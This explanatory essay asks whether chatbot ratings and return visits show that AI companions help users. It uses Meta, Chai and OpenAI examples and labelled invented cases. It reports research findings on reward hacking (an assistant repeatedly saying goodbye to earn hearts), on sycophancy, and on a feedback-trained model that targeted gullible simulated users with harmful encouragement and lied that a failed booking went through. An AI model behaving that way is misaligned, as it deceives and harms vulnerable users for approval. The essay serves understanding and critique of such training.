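# Thumbs-up ratings and return visits as signs that chatbots and AI companions help their users

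## What chatbot makers measure, and what wellbeing is

Chatbots are computer programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language. Some people use one as a friend, partner or confidant. A chatbot used this way is an AI companion, whether it was built for that purpose, like Replika and Character.AI, or is offered as a general assistant, like ChatGPT. Companies judge these products, and partly train them, by how well users rate the replies and whether users come back. Both measures are quick and easy to collect. It is much less clear how much anyone can learn from them about wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person.

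In an invented case, a man named Martin moves to a new city and starts telling a chatbot about his day before he goes to sleep. The replies are kind and quick. He clicks thumbs-up on the ones that touch him and gives five stars when the app asks for a score. Six months later he talks to it for an hour every night and no longer returns calls from two old friends, because he has already told the chatbot his news. The company's data would show daily use, long sessions, a top satisfaction score and no complaints, but not that he had stopped returning his friends' calls.

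The figures would look the same for Owen, who talks to the chatbot nightly through a bad winter, uses it to practise a difficult call to his brother, and then makes the call. In spring he may need the chatbot less and open it once a month, if at all, which the company would count as a loss. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the general point that retention targets reward continued use even when using the product less would be the better outcome.

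### How many people confide in chatbots

People like Martin appear in surveys. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), one American called AI "a comforting companion" after a day's work, and another, whose health keeps them isolated, relied on it for their social needs.

Estimates of how many such people there are depend heavily on the question. The Elon survey, from May 2026, counted 27% of US adult internet users as AI companion users, but it included anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes. Amusement was by far the most common purpose (66% of the group), while 38% wanted personal advice, 32% talked about feelings, 20% wanted company when lonely and 9% had romantic chats. About one in ten of all US adult internet users therefore used chatbots for personal advice, and one in twenty for company when lonely. The loneliness figure also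 varies with the wording, since 38% of the same group agreed that they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone, nearly twice as many as had selected loneliness as a purpose.

The figures are higher among young people. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) reports that in a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Nearly half of the 11- to 25-year-olds surveyed in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot, according to Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026). The figure was lower in a 2026 YouGov survey, in which 15% of Australians said they had shared personal thoughts or feelings with a chatbot. Surveys that ask only about a person's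 main use probably miss a lot of companionship use. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which is separate from Elon's similarly titled work, found that 46.8% of participants who did not name companionship as their main use still described their chatbot in terms of companionship.

Emotional use of chatbots looks much less common when researchers count conversations instead of people. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT Media Lab, drew on an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. The vast majority showed no sign of affective use, meaning use for emotional support, closeness or sharing feelings. This is compatible with the survey figures, because someone who asks a chatbot about a divorce once and about spreadsheets three hundred times counts fully in a survey but hardly at all in a log. OpenAI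 also found that heavy affective use was concentrated in a small group, and warned that platform-wide averages may hide what happens to these users. A company that looks only at its overall ratings could likewise miss someone like Martin.

### What the companies count

A thumbs rating is a click on thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a reply. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) examined ChatGPT's interface as it stood in 2023 and 2024. Users could also add a comment, and when they requested a second attempt at a reply, ChatGPT asked whether the new one was better, worse or the same. Sometimes it showed two replies side by side and asked which the user preferred. These choices can be used to train reward models, programs that predict which replies people will like and whose scores then steer the chatbot's training.

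Satisfaction scores come from a short survey, often a single question answered on a scale of one to five. For the Net Promoter Score, a common variant, users rate how likely they are to recommend the product from 0 to 10. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or lower. Clicks, choices and scores are all forms of approval, meaning signs that a user likes a reply or product at the time of answering.

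Retention is the share of users who come back within a set time, which companies can measure without asking users anything. If 1,000 people first open an app on Monday and 400 of them open it again on Tuesday, its one-day retention is 40%. Companies also calculate retention over a week or a month. Session length is how long a user stays, in minutes or in turns (one message each way). Both measure engagement, which is how often and how much people use a product, whether or not it helps them.

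Session length is the hardest of these measures to interpret. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied logs from a coding assistant inside Google and found that conversations in which programmers sounded displeased ran to about ten turns, against six for the pleased and four for the neutral. Presumably the displeased programmers stayed because the assistant was not working. But in the Alexa Prize, a 2017 contest in which owners of Amazon's Echo speakers chatted with competing programs, longer conversations went with more praise from users, though only moderately, according to *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020). Session length makes it hard to tell whether a person in distress late at night is more like a programmer trying to finish a task or someone chatting for fun.

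### Who answers, and who is missing

Most replies get no rating. The 372 programmers in the Google logs rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), and 2% of conversations included a rating. Nam and colleagues attribute this to low motivation, since people do not like to interrupt their work. Even in the Alexa Prize, fewer than half of the conversations ended with a score; in the others, the user quit without giving one.

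People who rate chatbot responses are probably not typical users. Among the 526 ChatGPT users whom Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed in May 2023, daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings, though the association was weak. Of the 78 who reported giving no feedback through the interface, about a third had not known they could. The sample was mostly young, mostly male and keen on AI, and the researchers don't claim it represents ChatGPT's users. If the pattern holds more widely, people who like a product enough to use it daily have more influence over it than people who rarely use it.

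Ratings also come early, since a user can click within seconds of reading, before trying the advice. In the interface that Cooper and Zafiroglu studied, users could not change a rating afterwards. Conversation logs can also miss what happens after a user takes the advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that users had taken on false beliefs or acted against their own values, including expressions of regret. It treats its counts as a likely lower bound, because a person who follows a chatbot's advice and regrets it may never go back to say so.

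Retention has the advantage of covering people who never rate anything. But as Nam and colleagues note, the data arrives late and doesn't show why people left. They treat a departure as a sign of dissatisfaction, which is reasonable for a work tool but wrong for Owen, who left because he had rung his brother. Usually nobody asks him why he left. Nobody asks Martin's friends for their view either, and they couldn't give it unprompted, because the interface accepts feedback only after a person has sent the chatbot a message.

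### Three accounts of wellbeing

Whether Martin is worse off at all depends on what wellbeing is. Philosophers commonly divide theories of wellbeing into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonism is the view that a life goes well to the extent that pleasant experience outweighs unpleasant experience over the whole of it. A thumbs-up is fair evidence of a pleasant moment, and 77% of the companion users in Elon University's survey said they often or sometimes feel better after talking with AI. But hedonism counts the whole life, and a pleasant hour adds less to it if it displaces a better one or makes the next day less pleasant. Anderson and colleagues also point to research in which people habituate, so short-term gains may not last. A good period of life can include discomfort too, as with their example of an athlete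 who hurts in the gym and is proud of a personal record. A return visit is weaker evidence than a thumbs-up, because people go back both to what they enjoy and to what briefly relieves their misery without ending it.

Desire theories hold that a life goes well when a person gets what he or she wants, whether or not a pleasant feeling follows. Of the accounts of wellbeing, this one gives the company's figures the most support, since people show what they want when they pick a reply or open an app. But people have longer-term desires as well as momentary ones. Anderson and colleagues mention the smoker who enjoys cigarettes but disdains the habit, and Martin may want tonight's conversation and also, more steadily, want to have friends. Parfit imagined an addictive drug that gives no pleasure, but whose user wakes each morning with an intense desire for it and always has a supply. Every one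 of those desires is satisfied, yet hardly anyone would say the drug had improved the user's life. Many desire theorists therefore count only what a person wants for life as a whole, or would still want after informed reflection, and a click is poor evidence of that.

Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Anderson and colleagues invoke two related views, Aristotle's flourishing through virtuous action and Martha Nussbaum's achievement of full human potential. Approval can be a misleading sign of these goods. Nam and colleagues concede about their own measure that a programmer may be pleased with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong, and such a programmer gains no knowledge. In Elon University's survey, 31% of companion users consider their chatbot a friend. One respondent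 objected that giving to others is "a very important element in real relationships", and that AI gets no self-worth from how its user feels about it. If that is right, Martin has lost something that his evenings with the chatbot can't replace, however highly he rates them.

### The questionnaires

The accounts of wellbeing disagree less often than such cases suggest, because isolated people tend to feel bad and to want company. Researchers who study chatbot users mostly measure wellbeing with questionnaires, without choosing among the accounts.

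A common questionnaire for loneliness is the ULS-8, which has eight statements from the longer UCLA Loneliness Scale. *Loneliness and socio-demographic predictors of life satisfaction among Saudi young adults* quotes two of them, "I lack companionship" and "There is no one I can turn to". People rate how often each statement applies to them, from 1 (never) to 4 (often). Researchers reverse the scores of positive statements, such as "I am an outgoing person", so that a higher total means more loneliness.

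A person can feel less lonely without gaining any company. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial with ChatGPT, therefore used both the ULS-8, which measures loneliness, and the Lubben Social Network Scale, which asks six questions about contact with family and friends, each scored from 0 to 5. Martin's loneliness score might well improve while his contact score falls.

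The trial measured emotional dependence with the "craving" part of the Affective Dependence Scale, which is about needing another person, reworded to be about the chatbot. Participants rated their distress at separation from the chatbot and their sense of needing it on a scale from 1 to 5. After a week of use they averaged 1.45, close to the minimum, so growing dependence in a few people would barely change the average. *Who's in Charge?* grades something similar from transcripts, and includes the words "I can't get through my day without you" in its example of the most severe level.

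The standard measure of life satisfaction is the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which the psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues published in 1985. Respondents rate five statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and decide for themselves what a satisfactory life would be. The Meaning in Life Questionnaire, by Michael Steger and colleagues (2006), also uses a seven-point scale, from "absolutely untrue" to "absolutely true". It measures having meaning ("I understand my life's meaning") separately from searching for it ("I am searching for meaning in my life").

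These measures are self-reports, like thumbs ratings, and a bad mood can affect the answers. But the questions are about the person's life, and the researcher decides when to ask them, so people who have lost interest in the chatbot can answer too. Participants still drop out of studies. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 2,539 people enrolled and 981 completed it.

### Proxies under pressure

Ratings and return visits are easy to measure, so they serve as proxies for whether a chatbot helps its users, which is hard to measure. A proxy can work well until somebody optimizes for it. Suppose a reply's rating depends on how much it helps and how much it flatters. While flattery varies little between replies, differences in rating come mostly from differences in help, and the rating is a decent guide. But training the chatbot for higher ratings preserves any change that raises them, and if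 flattery is easier to increase than help, most of the gain will be flattery. Where the two conflict, as when the useful reply is unwelcome, the rating can rise while the help declines. The original correlation between ratings and help held among replies that nobody had yet selected for their ratings. Anderson and colleagues explain that developers rely on such proxies anyway because regret, or progress towards a goal, shows up late and is hard to observe at scale, and training tends to use whatever signal is plentiful.

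## How ratings and return visits shape a chatbot

When a user clicks thumbs-up, the company logs the click and can use it to train the next version of its chatbot. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives an unusually full account of this process. It describes 15 successive versions of a chatbot that plays characters users create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by the spring of 2025, all with the goal of raising engagement.

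### From a click to a reward model

Meta built the chatbot on Llama 3.1, a language model, which is a program that writes by predicting one word after another. Its predictions depend on 70 billion numbers, called parameters, and training means adjusting them.

The engineers start with logs of conversations and records of whether users wrote back, asked for a different reply or left an emoji. This is far too much data to use in full, so they take a sample. They remove material that fails privacy or safety checks, discard near-duplicates and limit each character to 3% of the conversations.

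Paid annotators then compare two possible replies to the same message and choose the more engaging one. Meta needs annotators for this because a user's thumbs-up is a verdict on one reply, with nothing to compare it to. The annotators' choices train the main reward model. The training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from two statisticians who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952:

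$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_c) - r_\theta(x, y_r)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the context, which consists of the character's description and the conversation so far. The annotator chose reply $y_c$ and rejected reply $y_r$. The reward model, whose parameters are $\theta$, gives each reply a score $r_\theta$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between the two scores into the reward model's estimate of the probability that the annotator would choose $y_c$. The loss $L$ is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, and training adjusts $\theta$ to make it small. If both replies get the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply scores two points higher, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13.

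Meta's annotators chose the more engaging reply, so a high score means that a reply is more engaging. The same formula would work if they had chosen the more truthful reply, or the one more likely to help. Even as a measure of engagement, the score is rough. The last reward model for which Nie and colleagues give figures agreed with annotators on about 75% of pairs from logged conversations and 65% of pairs from live chats, compared with 50% for guessing.

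Meta accounts for users' own behaviour with separate models called classifiers, each of which estimates the probability of a single event. One estimates how likely the user is to write again within ten minutes of a reply, and another how likely the user is to give the reply a thumbs-up. Meta also tried to predict heart reactions, thumbs-down and written feedback, but found the first two signals the most reliable.

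### From scores to a changed chatbot

The engineers first use the scores to pick example replies for the chatbot to learn to imitate. For each sampled conversation, a model writes several candidate replies. The classifiers' predictions of further messages and thumbs-ups help rank these candidates, and the engineers keep the best one if its score is high enough.

In the next step, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes several replies to a logged message, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty stops the chatbot from drifting too far from earlier versions. When Meta trained on conversations with the latest version instead of older ones, users who chatted at all chatted 10.6% more. But the score covers only the next reply, so it doesn't account for what happens to the user an hour or a month later.

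Meta kept the predictions of thumbs-up clicks out of reinforcement learning because they were too easy to exploit. Users tended to skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the classifier scored long answers higher than questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. Nie and colleagues compare this to the sycophancy of ChatGPT. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 included a reward based on thumbs ratings.

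How much harm a click signal does depends on its weight, as an example with invented numbers shows. A user asks the chatbot about a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and has a predicted thumbs score of 0.55. A flattering reply scores 0.6 on the main reward and 0.85 on predicted thumbs. Suppose the company adds the two, multiplying the thumbs score by a weight $w$:

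- honest reply: $0.8 + 0.55w$
- flattering reply: $0.6 + 0.85w$

The flattering reply starts 0.2 behind the honest reply and gains 0.3 on it for each unit of weight, so it comes out ahead once $w$ passes 0.2/0.3, or two thirds. The honest reply still leads by 1.075 to 1.025 at a weight of 0.5, but it trails by 1.35 to 1.45 at a weight of 1. This can happen without anyone at the company choosing flattery. Two thirds is not a safe limit in general, because each conversation has its own threshold. If the flattering reply scored 0.78 on the main reward, the threshold would be about 0.07.

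Nie and colleagues do not give the weight of their click predictions, but another team at Meta published such weights. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the company's general assistant, Meta AI, to earn more heart reactions. They gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and compared three versions in which hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. (Each goal had its own set of training messages, so the weights were combined less directly than in the invented example.) In an A/B test with at least a million messages per version, the weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the weight of 0.3 by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16% respectively.

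Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart, so a 28% rise means just 280 more hearts per million replies. The training that produced this rise changed how the assistant talked to everyone. It became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also started saying goodbye too often. Users like to leave a heart as they sign off, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who showed no sign of leaving. Han and colleagues regard this as reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what it was supposed to measure. They could spot it because a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye is obviously broken, but slightly too much praise would be much harder to notice.

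### The A/B test

Meta ran a seven-day A/B test before each new version of its character chatbot replaced the old one. Typically, 10% of traffic went to the new version and another 10% to the current one. Meta then compared the two groups on engagement breadth and engagement depth.

Breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active:

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} Y_{i,d}\right)$$

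There are $n$ users in the group and $D$ days in the test, and $Y_{i,d}$ is 1 if user $i$ was active on day $d$ and 0 otherwise. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the chatbot at all:

$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i}$$

$S_i$ is the number of messages that user $i$ sent during the test, and $A_i$ is 1 if the user sent any and 0 otherwise. The lift is the percentage by which the new version's figure exceeds the old version's.

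An example with five invented users shows the difference. Martin and Owen appeared in earlier examples, and Ana, Ben and Dev are new. Both groups contain the same five people, and only Martin's behaviour differs between them.

| User | Days active | Messages, old version | Messages, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Ben | 3 | 30 | 30 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Owen | 1 | 10 | 10 |
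| Martin | 7 | 140 | 340 |

The five users were active on 13 of a possible 35 days, so breadth is 37% with either version. With the old version, the four people who used the chatbot sent 200 messages, which gives a depth of 50. With the new version, Martin can't stop writing to the chatbot, even during meetings and late into the night. The total reaches 400 messages, and depth rises to 100. The company would record a lift of 100%, though the other four users behaved exactly as before and Martin is in trouble. The formula would give the same result if he had sent those extra messages while happily writing a novel with the chatbot's help.

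Depth can also rise because someone leaves. If Owen stops using the old version altogether, depth is averaged over only the remaining three users and rises from 50 to 63. Breadth does reflect his absence, falling from 37% to 34%.

In a real test, one person has little effect on the results, but a small group can have a large one. Take 1,000 active users who send an average of 50 messages a week. If 20 of them each send 485 more, depth rises by 19.4% even if the other 980 change nothing. Meta's largest recorded lift in depth was also 19.4%, for version 13 in January 2025. Nie and colleagues publish only averages, so nobody outside the company can tell whether most users chatted a little more or a few chatted far more. The largest lift in breadth was 8.8%, for version 14 a month later. A few people could less easily produce a rise like that, because nobody can be active on more than seven days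 a week.

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight public releases as improvements in both breadth and depth. Their detailed results support only six, because version 8 had lower breadth than its predecessor (by 0.38%, well within the margin of error) and version 12 had lower depth. Some of the gains came from new features. Version 10, for instance, could send pictures without being asked, and its breadth was 2.1% higher than version 9's.

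### When the reward model was wrong

Version 12, from November 2024, is the one clear failure. In its A/B test, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%, although its reward model scores had suggested an exceptionally engaging chatbot. Before a release, Meta has the new and old versions answer the same messages and counts how often the reward model scores the new reply higher. This win rate had mostly been between 50% and 65%, but for version 12 it reached 70.7% on messages from ordinary users.

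Nie and colleagues blame overfitting. The reward model had learned from a limited range of replies, and training pushed the chatbot towards replies outside that range, where the model's scores were unreliable. One warning sign was that the new version won only 43.7% of comparisons on messages from Meta's internal testers. The team concluded that win rates should stay below 65%, and they write that later versions kept to this limit. But version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on users' messages and produced the largest rise in breadth. Version 11 also exceeded the limit, at 66.5%, and did well. The gap between the win rates on users' and testers' messages looks like a better warning. It was 27 points for version 12, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. This is only a guess, because it rests on a single failure.

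Meta caught the mistake by checking the reward model against engagement, but it had no comparable check on engagement itself. If version 12 had raised engagement depth by making a few thousand people miserable and unable to stop using it, it would have passed Meta's check.

CharacterFlywheel does not measure users' wellbeing. Nie and colleagues mention "well-being" once as a purpose of the product, alongside entertainment and social connections. They track engagement, win rates, scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and some characteristics of the replies, such as length, emojis, needless refusals and preachiness. One measure, "positive sentiment", rose from 47% to 63% between versions 1 and 8, but it describes the chatbot's tone, not the user's mood. Meta's safety checks block some harmful messages, which may well protect people, but they don't measure wellbeing either. Nobody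 asked the users whether they were lonelier or wished they used the chatbot less. A seven-day test would be too short to detect most such changes anyway.

### Chai's earlier experiment

Chai Research trained a companion this way and published the results before Meta did. It runs an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argued that the point of such a chatbot is to be entertaining, and that people who are entertained will talk for longer and come back. They labelled replies by what users did next, so they did not need annotators. A reply counted as good if the user kept writing after it, and bad if the user pressed the button for a different one.

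Chai trained a reward model on these labels and did not change the chatbot's parameters. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies, and the app showed the user the one the reward model scored highest. In the retention experiment, Chai gave separate groups of new users chatbots whose reward models had different targets, and compared each group with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
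|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% rise would bring that to 13.

The table shows that long conversations and return visits are different things. Avoiding replies that users wanted to replace hardly lengthened conversations, yet it raised retention twice as much as training for continued conversation did. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar split with Zo, an older chatbot, whose users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions overall. The kind of engagement a company chooses therefore affects how its chatbot behaves. Chai's "keeps writing" label counts the last reply of every conversation as a failure, even a kind goodnight to someone who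 needs to sleep. Training on that label discourages goodbyes, whereas training on hearts made Meta's assistant say goodbye too often.

Star ratings were much less useful to Chai. Users gave four stars, the top mark, in 84% of ratings, so the ratings did little to separate good replies from excellent ones. A reward model trained to predict four-star replies had no clear effect on conversation length (+1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points). A model trained to avoid one-star replies lengthened conversations by 8.7%.

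Irvine and colleagues did not measure wellbeing either. Later in 2023, Chai surveyed 5,260 people inside its app, and 72% of the women agreed that social chatbots had been good for their mental health (Lu and Zhang, 2023, *Social AI Improves Well-Being Among Female Young Adults*). Lu had also worked on the training paper. The survey cannot support the title's claim, because it had no comparison group, questioned each person only once, and missed anyone who had quit the app in a bad state.

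Chai has kept this approach since. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) again judged the company's chatbots by engagement and 30-day retention, with 5,000 new users for each chatbot. Chai Research's *AI Post Training* describes reinforcement learning on a far larger model and advertises a talk about "optimizing for user retention". Chai's chatbots may also message people who are offline and ask them to come back, according to *Chai AI*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, so return visits are not always spontaneous.

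eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* also shows that training on users' conversations had spread. Three of the four companies questioned (Chai, Character.AI and Nomi) reported using customers' conversation histories to train their models between July and September 2025. Chai added that it penalizes toxic replies during training with a "Family Friendly Score", so engagement is no longer its only target. In a July 2026 press release, *Conversation with CHAI AI* (PR Newswire), the company reported yearly revenue of more than 100 million dollars and spoke of protecting customers' "long-term wellbeing". Its listed steps were moderation, human oversight and attempts by staff to break the safety system, and it did not mention measuring how its customers fare.

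### Training that singles out susceptible users

Meta and Chai both judged their chatbots by averages over many users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied what such averages might hide. They trained a small version of Llama on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, using a method that learns from ratings of single replies and doesn't need pairs of replies to compare. A second language model simulated the users and decided on the ratings.

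In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as going back to drugs. Williams and colleagues made some users "gameable", meaning that they gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them. The rest preferred sound advice. Each conversation came with background on the user, which for the gameable ones suggested a gullible or dependent person. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them and kept giving everyone else appropriate advice. Telling the two groups apart earned the highest reward, because the chatbot could get thumbs-ups from the 2% without losing them from the 98%. The result held when the background did not say outright that the user was gullible.

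The researchers' remedies were only partly effective. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better, but it had a side effect in a different test, where a booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. The chatbot trained without the filter learned to lie that the booking had gone through, while the one trained with it learned to talk users out of the trip instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the harmful behavior, and when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot scored no worse than before training. When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's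 own good.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. It shows what training does if some people give a thumbs-up to encouragement that harms them, but it can't show how many real people do. Williams and colleagues reasonably reply that a very small minority is enough, and add that testing this on real people in crisis would be unethical. But they trained the therapist chatbot only on conversations of this kind. Such conversations would be a small part of a general chatbot's data, so training might push it less towards singling people out.

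Researchers have since begun to test for manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the US, the UK and India on decisions about public policy, finance and health. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (November 2026) focuses on manipulation aimed at vulnerable users.

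Meta's experiment with hearts is the closest thing to a trial with real users. Han and colleagues found the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people like Martin are most likely to be. They sorted the results by type of conversation, not by type of person, so it is unknown whether the assistant had learned to treat its more susceptible users differently.

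## The case for trusting users' ratings and return visits

People who defend ratings and return visits think that a user's own verdict is the best evidence of whether a chatbot helps, and that a company should have a strong reason before it overrules one. They can accept that ratings sometimes mislead. Meta's assistant, for example, learned to say goodbye too often because users liked to leave a heart as they signed off. There are four main arguments for trusting users' verdicts despite such cases.

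### People know their own lives

The oldest argument starts from the premise that adults usually know their own interests better than anyone else does. They act on that knowledge when they rate a reply or open an app again, so a company can learn more about what is good for them from their ratings and visits than from an outsider's opinion. John Stuart Mill defended the premise in *On Liberty* (1859), writing that ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's about their own feelings and circumstances.

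Martin, for instance, knows how his evenings felt before he had the chatbot, and whether the two friends he no longer calls were good company. A psychologist reading his transcripts would see only what he typed. It is less certain that Martin's clicks reflect what he knows. He may know that he is losing touch with people and still give a kind reply a thumbs-up, because he is rating only the reply.

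Another problem is that a reward model learns from many people's clicks at once, whereas Mill argued that each person should have authority over their own life. Martin therefore gets a chatbot shaped partly by strangers who may want something quite different from it.

### Disappointed users leave

A thumbs-up takes almost no effort and may express only politeness or a good mood. People who return spend time and sometimes money, and they have had a chance to see how the last conversation turned out. If users are free to leave, and those the chatbot doesn't help tend to do so, then most of the people still using it after some months are people it helps.

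A hypothetical example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a chatbot helps half of its new users. Of those it helps, 80% click thumbs-up, and so do 40% of the others. The chatbot then helps two thirds of the users who click, only a little more than the half it helps among all new users. Now suppose 95% of the helped users return each week, but only 70% of the others do. After ten weeks, about 60% of the helped users remain ($0.95^{10}$) and about 3% of the others ($0.7^{10}$), so more than 95% of the remaining users are helped users.

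This conclusion depends on the 70% weekly return rate for people the chatbot doesn't help. If they returned as reliably as the people it helps, ten weeks of visits would not be evidence that it helps someone. If they returned slightly more reliably, at 97% a week, only 45% of the remaining users would be people it helps, and a long record of visits would be a mildly bad sign.

Some disappointed users do leave. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum. Some users who were tired of ChatGPT's flattery had moved to a competitor, and one had stopped talking to AI about personal matters.

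There is also some evidence that users who rate sessions more highly are more likely to return. McAlister, Jewell and Huberty's *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* covers 5,082 paying users of Mental, an app aimed mainly at men. Almost a third never came back after their first session. For each extra star a user gave a session, the odds of another session were 1.35 times as high, which would raise a 90% chance of returning to about 92%. The link is small, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's mental health improved. Their firm also had the app's maker as a client.

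### Who else would decide?

Any measure other than the user's own choice requires somebody, in practice the company, to decide what counts as doing well. Companies have no business deciding how adults should live, so they should go by what users choose. Unlike the arguments from self-knowledge and from leaving, this one is about who has the authority to decide, so a person can accept it and still believe that people often choose badly.

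Philosophers' disagreement about wellbeing strengthens the case for trusting users' ratings and return visits. If a company trains its chatbot to discourage Martin's nightly visits because they crowd out friendship, it has sided with the objective-list theorists without his agreement.

In 2020, when Replika was using OpenAI's language model, some OpenAI employees thought it too risky to let a companion app use the model, while others said that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, adopted the principle "treat adult users like adults" in a post of August 2025 (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). That October he used it to justify erotica for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*).

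Altman added that the principle will sometimes mean "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want". Mill made a similar exception. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But a company that pushes back for this reason needs to know what its users really want, and it may not be able to learn that from their clicks alone.

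Some users explicitly ask for less flattery. About 8% of the discussion that Noshin and colleagues collected was about custom instructions to make ChatGPT less flattering, and one user had told it to challenge faulty reasoning. A company could follow such an instruction without imposing its own idea of a good life, even if the same user sometimes gives flattery a thumbs-up.

The argument against paternalism supports people's freedom to use a flattering chatbot, but it doesn't justify a company's decision to train the chatbot to flatter them. A company that trains on clicks has already made a decision for its users by choosing which behaviour to reward, and Chai got different chatbots depending on that choice.

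### What a thumbs-down catches

The most modest argument is that a thumbs-down is good evidence of a real fault, even if a thumbs-up is weak evidence that the chatbot helped. People seldom complain when nothing is wrong, and they can easily notice many faults, such as a misread question, a needless refusal or a preachy tone.

In its 2026 release notes, OpenAI credits user feedback with improvements to the tone, relevance and flow of GPT-5.3 Instant, and says that problems of this kind "don't always show up in benchmarks". Users also report more serious faults. In the Reddit discussions, one person gave ChatGPT weak business ideas and found that it supported every one. Another, who has anxiety, complained that it gave them illness statistics without question, which kept the worry going.

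But people can report only the faults they see. The person with the business ideas knew they were weak. Another user believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it, and had no reason to click thumbs-down until they realized how little the praise meant and lost all motivation. Users can also click thumbs-down on an honest reply because it contains bad news, so a company would do well to check what the complaint was about before training its model against the reply.

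### How OpenAI defends retention

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on August 4, 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether people return within a day, a week or a month, and treats a return as a sign that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, later repeated this almost word for word to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

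It makes sense to separate return visits from time spent, and OpenAI said that less time in the product is often a sign of success. After withdrawing an update that April, the company also conceded that it needed better measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether people "liked the answer in the moment".

"Our goals are aligned with yours," OpenAI wrote, on the grounds that people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want more of it and keep subscribing. Even if that is true, return visits are a sign of help only if people who come back mostly do so because ChatGPT helps them. Habit or loneliness could bring them back too.

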